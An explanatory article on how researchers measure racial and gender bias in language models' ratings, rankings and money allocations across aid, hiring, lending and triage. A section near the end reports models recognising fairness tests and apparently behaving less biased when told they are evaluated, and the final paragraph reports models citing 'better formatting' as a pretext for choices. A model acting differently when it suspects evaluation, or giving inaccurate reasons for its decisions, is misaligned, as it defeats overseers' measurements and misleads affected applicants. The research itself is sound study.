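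When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind white claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, a gap just short of statistical significance, and Black claimants did about as well as white claimants. Only Asian claimants, then, clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage. The models never rated requests in groups, so this reversal could come from the switch to ranking or from seeing the requests together.

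In a third format, the models divided $10,000 among the claimants. Some prompts contained a matched bundle, in which the same request appeared under several names, and others contained a disguised bundle, in which the requests differed too. The median model gave everyone the same amount in every matched bundle that varied race, but in only 2 percent of the disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 in matched bundles to $121 in disguised ones, and Lukk concludes that matched comparisons understate the disparities that models produce in more realistic settings.

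Some of that increase may be noise. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so they would be above zero even if no model had a racial preference. If the amounts varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average gap of about $50 over Lukk's 120 disguised bundles. Equal splitting removes this variation from the matched bundles. Measuring how much of the $121 is noise would require placebo bundles, in which the requests differ but all the names suggest the same group.

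### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included such placebos when they tested whether the reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5). In each domain, they combined 12 files with 40 names. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked files in bundles of four. The disguised bundles mixed strong and weak files, and each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

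The main test, fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between ratings and rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The plan also included 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats, and Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

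The ratings still leaned in the direction Lukk had found. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, but only 0.003 points higher in triage. The lending result was nearly significant after the correction. Its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, and the threshold for a single significant result among 36 is 0.0014. Because Lukk's study had already predicted the direction, a small rating advantage for Black applicants remains plausible.

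### Which effects the study rules out

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests to check whether their data exclude effects as large as Lukk's. Their ratings data do exclude them. The largest plausible advantage for Black applicants is 0.084 points in hiring, about 0.07 in lending and about 0.02 in triage, compared with Lukk's 0.090. But Lukk's figure has a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.14 points, and their hiring estimate of 0.047 is not significantly different from it, so the true effect could still be similar in both studies.

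For rankings in hiring, the original 150 disguised bundles were too few to exclude a gap of 0.067 positions, the size of Lukk's Asian penalty. The researchers disclose that they added 600 bundles after seeing that result. The combined data rule out a gap of more than 0.052 positions between Black and white candidates, so any such gap is smaller than Lukk's Asian-white gap. But Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, and the hiring data don't test whether Asian candidates face one.

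The lending and triage rankings are less informative. The smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, which are 2 and 3.5 times the size of Lukk's Asian penalty. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as that penalty in either domain.

To check that their analysis could find a real disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. On a scale where 1 is roughly one rank position, they recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. They also recovered 0.08 of a planted 0.10 and 0.03 of a planted 0.05, but the confidence intervals for both included zero. The analysis would therefore detect a large disparity, but the sizes in dispute are near the bottom of the planted range. The check also tests only the analysis, not whether these prompts would bring out a preference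 that a model has. A researcher could test that by instructing a model to favour one group.

The researchers then gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Black claimants gained 0.193 points in the ratings and Asian claimants lost 0.064 positions in the rankings, the same directions as before. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the rerun doesn't show whether the reversal depends on the aid requests. The results may also differ because Lukk's ranking prompt required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

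### Ties and forced choices

The models ranked the applicants equally in all of Vohra and Ravikiran's matched bundles, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In the racial comparisons, the applications were identical apart from the names, and the prompt allowed equal ranks, so a tie was the obvious answer. These ties are therefore not evidence of fairness, or of any preference. A model that would approve a file 52 percent of the time under one name and 50 percent under another could still recognise that the two files are identical apart from the name when it sees them together, and call them a tie.

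Models split the money equally just as often when matched requests differed by hobby as when they differed by race. This is evidence against Lukk's suggestion that equal splitting was specific to race and gender. Lukk made this suggestion because models rarely split the money equally when the requests gave different causes for the hardship. But a donor could reasonably care whether someone lost a job through layoffs or drinking, so a hobby is a better control.

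Forbidding ties creates a different problem, because it forces the model to choose even when it has no preference. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of résumés that differed in an activities and interests section, which could suggest ethnic background. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of pairs a tie. When ties were forbidden, the models usually picked whichever résumé came first, and the selection rate for other groups was 0.39 times that of the Anglo applicants they were compared with.

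Chen and Xiao call that ratio spurious because it disappeared when they allowed ties. But if they showed these pairs in both orders, as they did in their main comparisons, a preference for the first résumé would help both groups equally and couldn't produce the ratio by itself. Allowing ties would also hide a weak preference for one group that matters only as a tiebreaker. The right format depends on the system being tested. If an employer's software has to fill ten interview slots from applicants the model rates equally, the tiebreaker decides who gets an interview.

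In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reworded one of two equally qualified résumés to make ties less automatic. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose between them 99 percent of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 18 percent of the time. When the researchers forced a choice, the models selected white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Women and Black candidates also did better when the models could decline to choose. The option to decline changed the size of the preference but not its overall direction.

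### List position and wording

Putting applicants side by side also means that one has to come first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised bundles, the first applicant gained 0.11 rank positions (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, about twice the largest demographic effect they found in the rankings (0.049). The difference is not significant, so the data don't establish that position matters more than race or gender.

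Position effects can be much larger when a model must choose between two options. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties were forbidden, the models reversed their verdict by choosing the same slot both times in 24 to 53 percent of pairs. Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that as the number of options grows, models' answers shift towards the start of the list, even though the correct answers are spread evenly. An employer who gives a model applications in order of arrival would therefore favour early applicants. Shuffling the list stops position from systematically helping any group, but each applicant's result still depends partly on luck.

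Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their rating instructions. With one of the new versions, applications under Black names averaged 3.01 points and those under white names averaged 3.43. The rewording caused little, if any, of this gap. The two groups had been given different applications, and those same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 with the original wording.

The cause was the schedule for assigning names. The number of applications and the number of names had a common factor, so the rotation kept pairing the same applications with the same names. For example, if 12 applications rotate through a list in which every fourth name is Black, each application always gets a name from the same group. When the researchers compared the groups only on applications they shared, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01 points. A new schedule that gave every application the same mix of groups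 also showed no effect. Anyone who tests part of a larger experiment should check that the groups still have the same applications.

Wording can still change the effect of other factors. Lukk's models gave more money to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who had caused their own. On a subset of the requests, the median gap was $165 with the original instructions and $381 when the prompt asked who was "most deserving of support".

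### Whether models recognise the test

A model might behave better when it recognises a test of fairness. To check whether the five models recognised the test, Vohra and Ravikiran started a new conversation, showed each model a request it had answered earlier, and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five options, including routine processing and a test of fairness, and the other was open-ended. The table gives the share of requests that the models called a test of fairness or bias.

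| Request | Chosen from five options | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, same group, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from the same group | 74% | 5% |
| One application | 50% | 0% |

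The models nearly always identified the matched comparison as a test, and they were just as likely to do so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Four copies of one application look like a test whatever differs between them. Every matched bundle was both recognisable as a test and identical in content, so the experiment can't show whether recognition contributed to the ties.

For the disguised bundles, whether a model appears to recognize a fairness test depends almost entirely on how it is asked. When "a test of fairness" was a listed option, models chose it for 70 percent of disguised bundles and 74 percent of placebo bundles, which had no racial contrast to detect. Listing the option apparently suggested the answer. An open question can undercount suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

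The same problem affects research on whether models can tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify transcripts of both. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 5 percent as tests when asked about the motivation behind the request, but more than 89 percent when asked where the request came from. Li and colleagues therefore focus on whether a model labels real tests as tests at a higher rate than ordinary conversations. A question that raises both rates equally doesn't improve that score.

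Researchers can also look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use this activity to partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones. This method avoids asking the model a leading question, but the classifier may pick up differences in style that have no effect on the model's decisions.

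Telling a model that it is being tested gives better evidence that recognition matters. Betley and colleagues added a sentence to their donation bet saying the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers argue that the models can't already have been treating the bet as a test, or the sentence would have changed nothing. But the sentence might also have reminded the models to be careful, which would reduce the bias even in a model that already suspected a test. Researchers could easily add the same sentence to a hiring experiment.

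Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that prompts resembling a bias test made six open-weight models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". The models may have learned to answer such tests cautiously. However, some of the prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun" where the ordinary version asked for any word, so those prompts also changed the task.

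### From the test to real use

Employers in field studies usually don't know they are being tested, and the researchers try to keep it that way. A matched bundle reveals the test by showing the versions together, like handing a recruiter four copies of one résumé with different names. The usual paired experiment on a model is closer to a field study, because the model sees only one version in each conversation. Vohra and Ravikiran's models never called single applications a test of fairness when describing them in their own words.

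An application shown on its own can still look artificial if the applicant is invented and the prompt is only a few lines long. But unless a model can phone applicants or look them up online, as an employer might, it sees only the text. A company can therefore change the name on a real application and use its own prompt, which would give the model little chance of telling the test from ordinary work. Outside researchers rarely have access to company prompts or real applications, and the company context they leave out can change the size of a racial gap.

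The output format should also match real use. Many companies connect models to other software through function calls, where the model returns its decision as structured data. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the yes-or-no decisions and disguised rankings with function calls and again found no significant racial gap in hiring. But the interval for the yes-or-no decisions runs from −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, so effects as large as many of those in the automated search are still possible.

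Vohra and Ravikiran, and separately Lukk, asked models to answer with only numbers and switched off or limited their reasoning wherever possible. Their results can therefore help show whether names influence decisions, but not whether an explanation would omit that influence. In a small rerun, Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, and the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009. These figures are too imprecise to establish that reasoning caused the drop, and they used the rerun to study ratings and recognition, not what the explanations disclosed.

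Castleman and colleagues read some of their models' brief justifications. A few described two candidates as equally qualified, then gave "better formatting" as the reason for choosing one, although the formatting was similar. Forcing a model to choose could produce such reasons even when race and gender play no part. Researchers should check how often these reasons appear when both candidates belong to the same demographic group before concluding that they hide a demographic preference.
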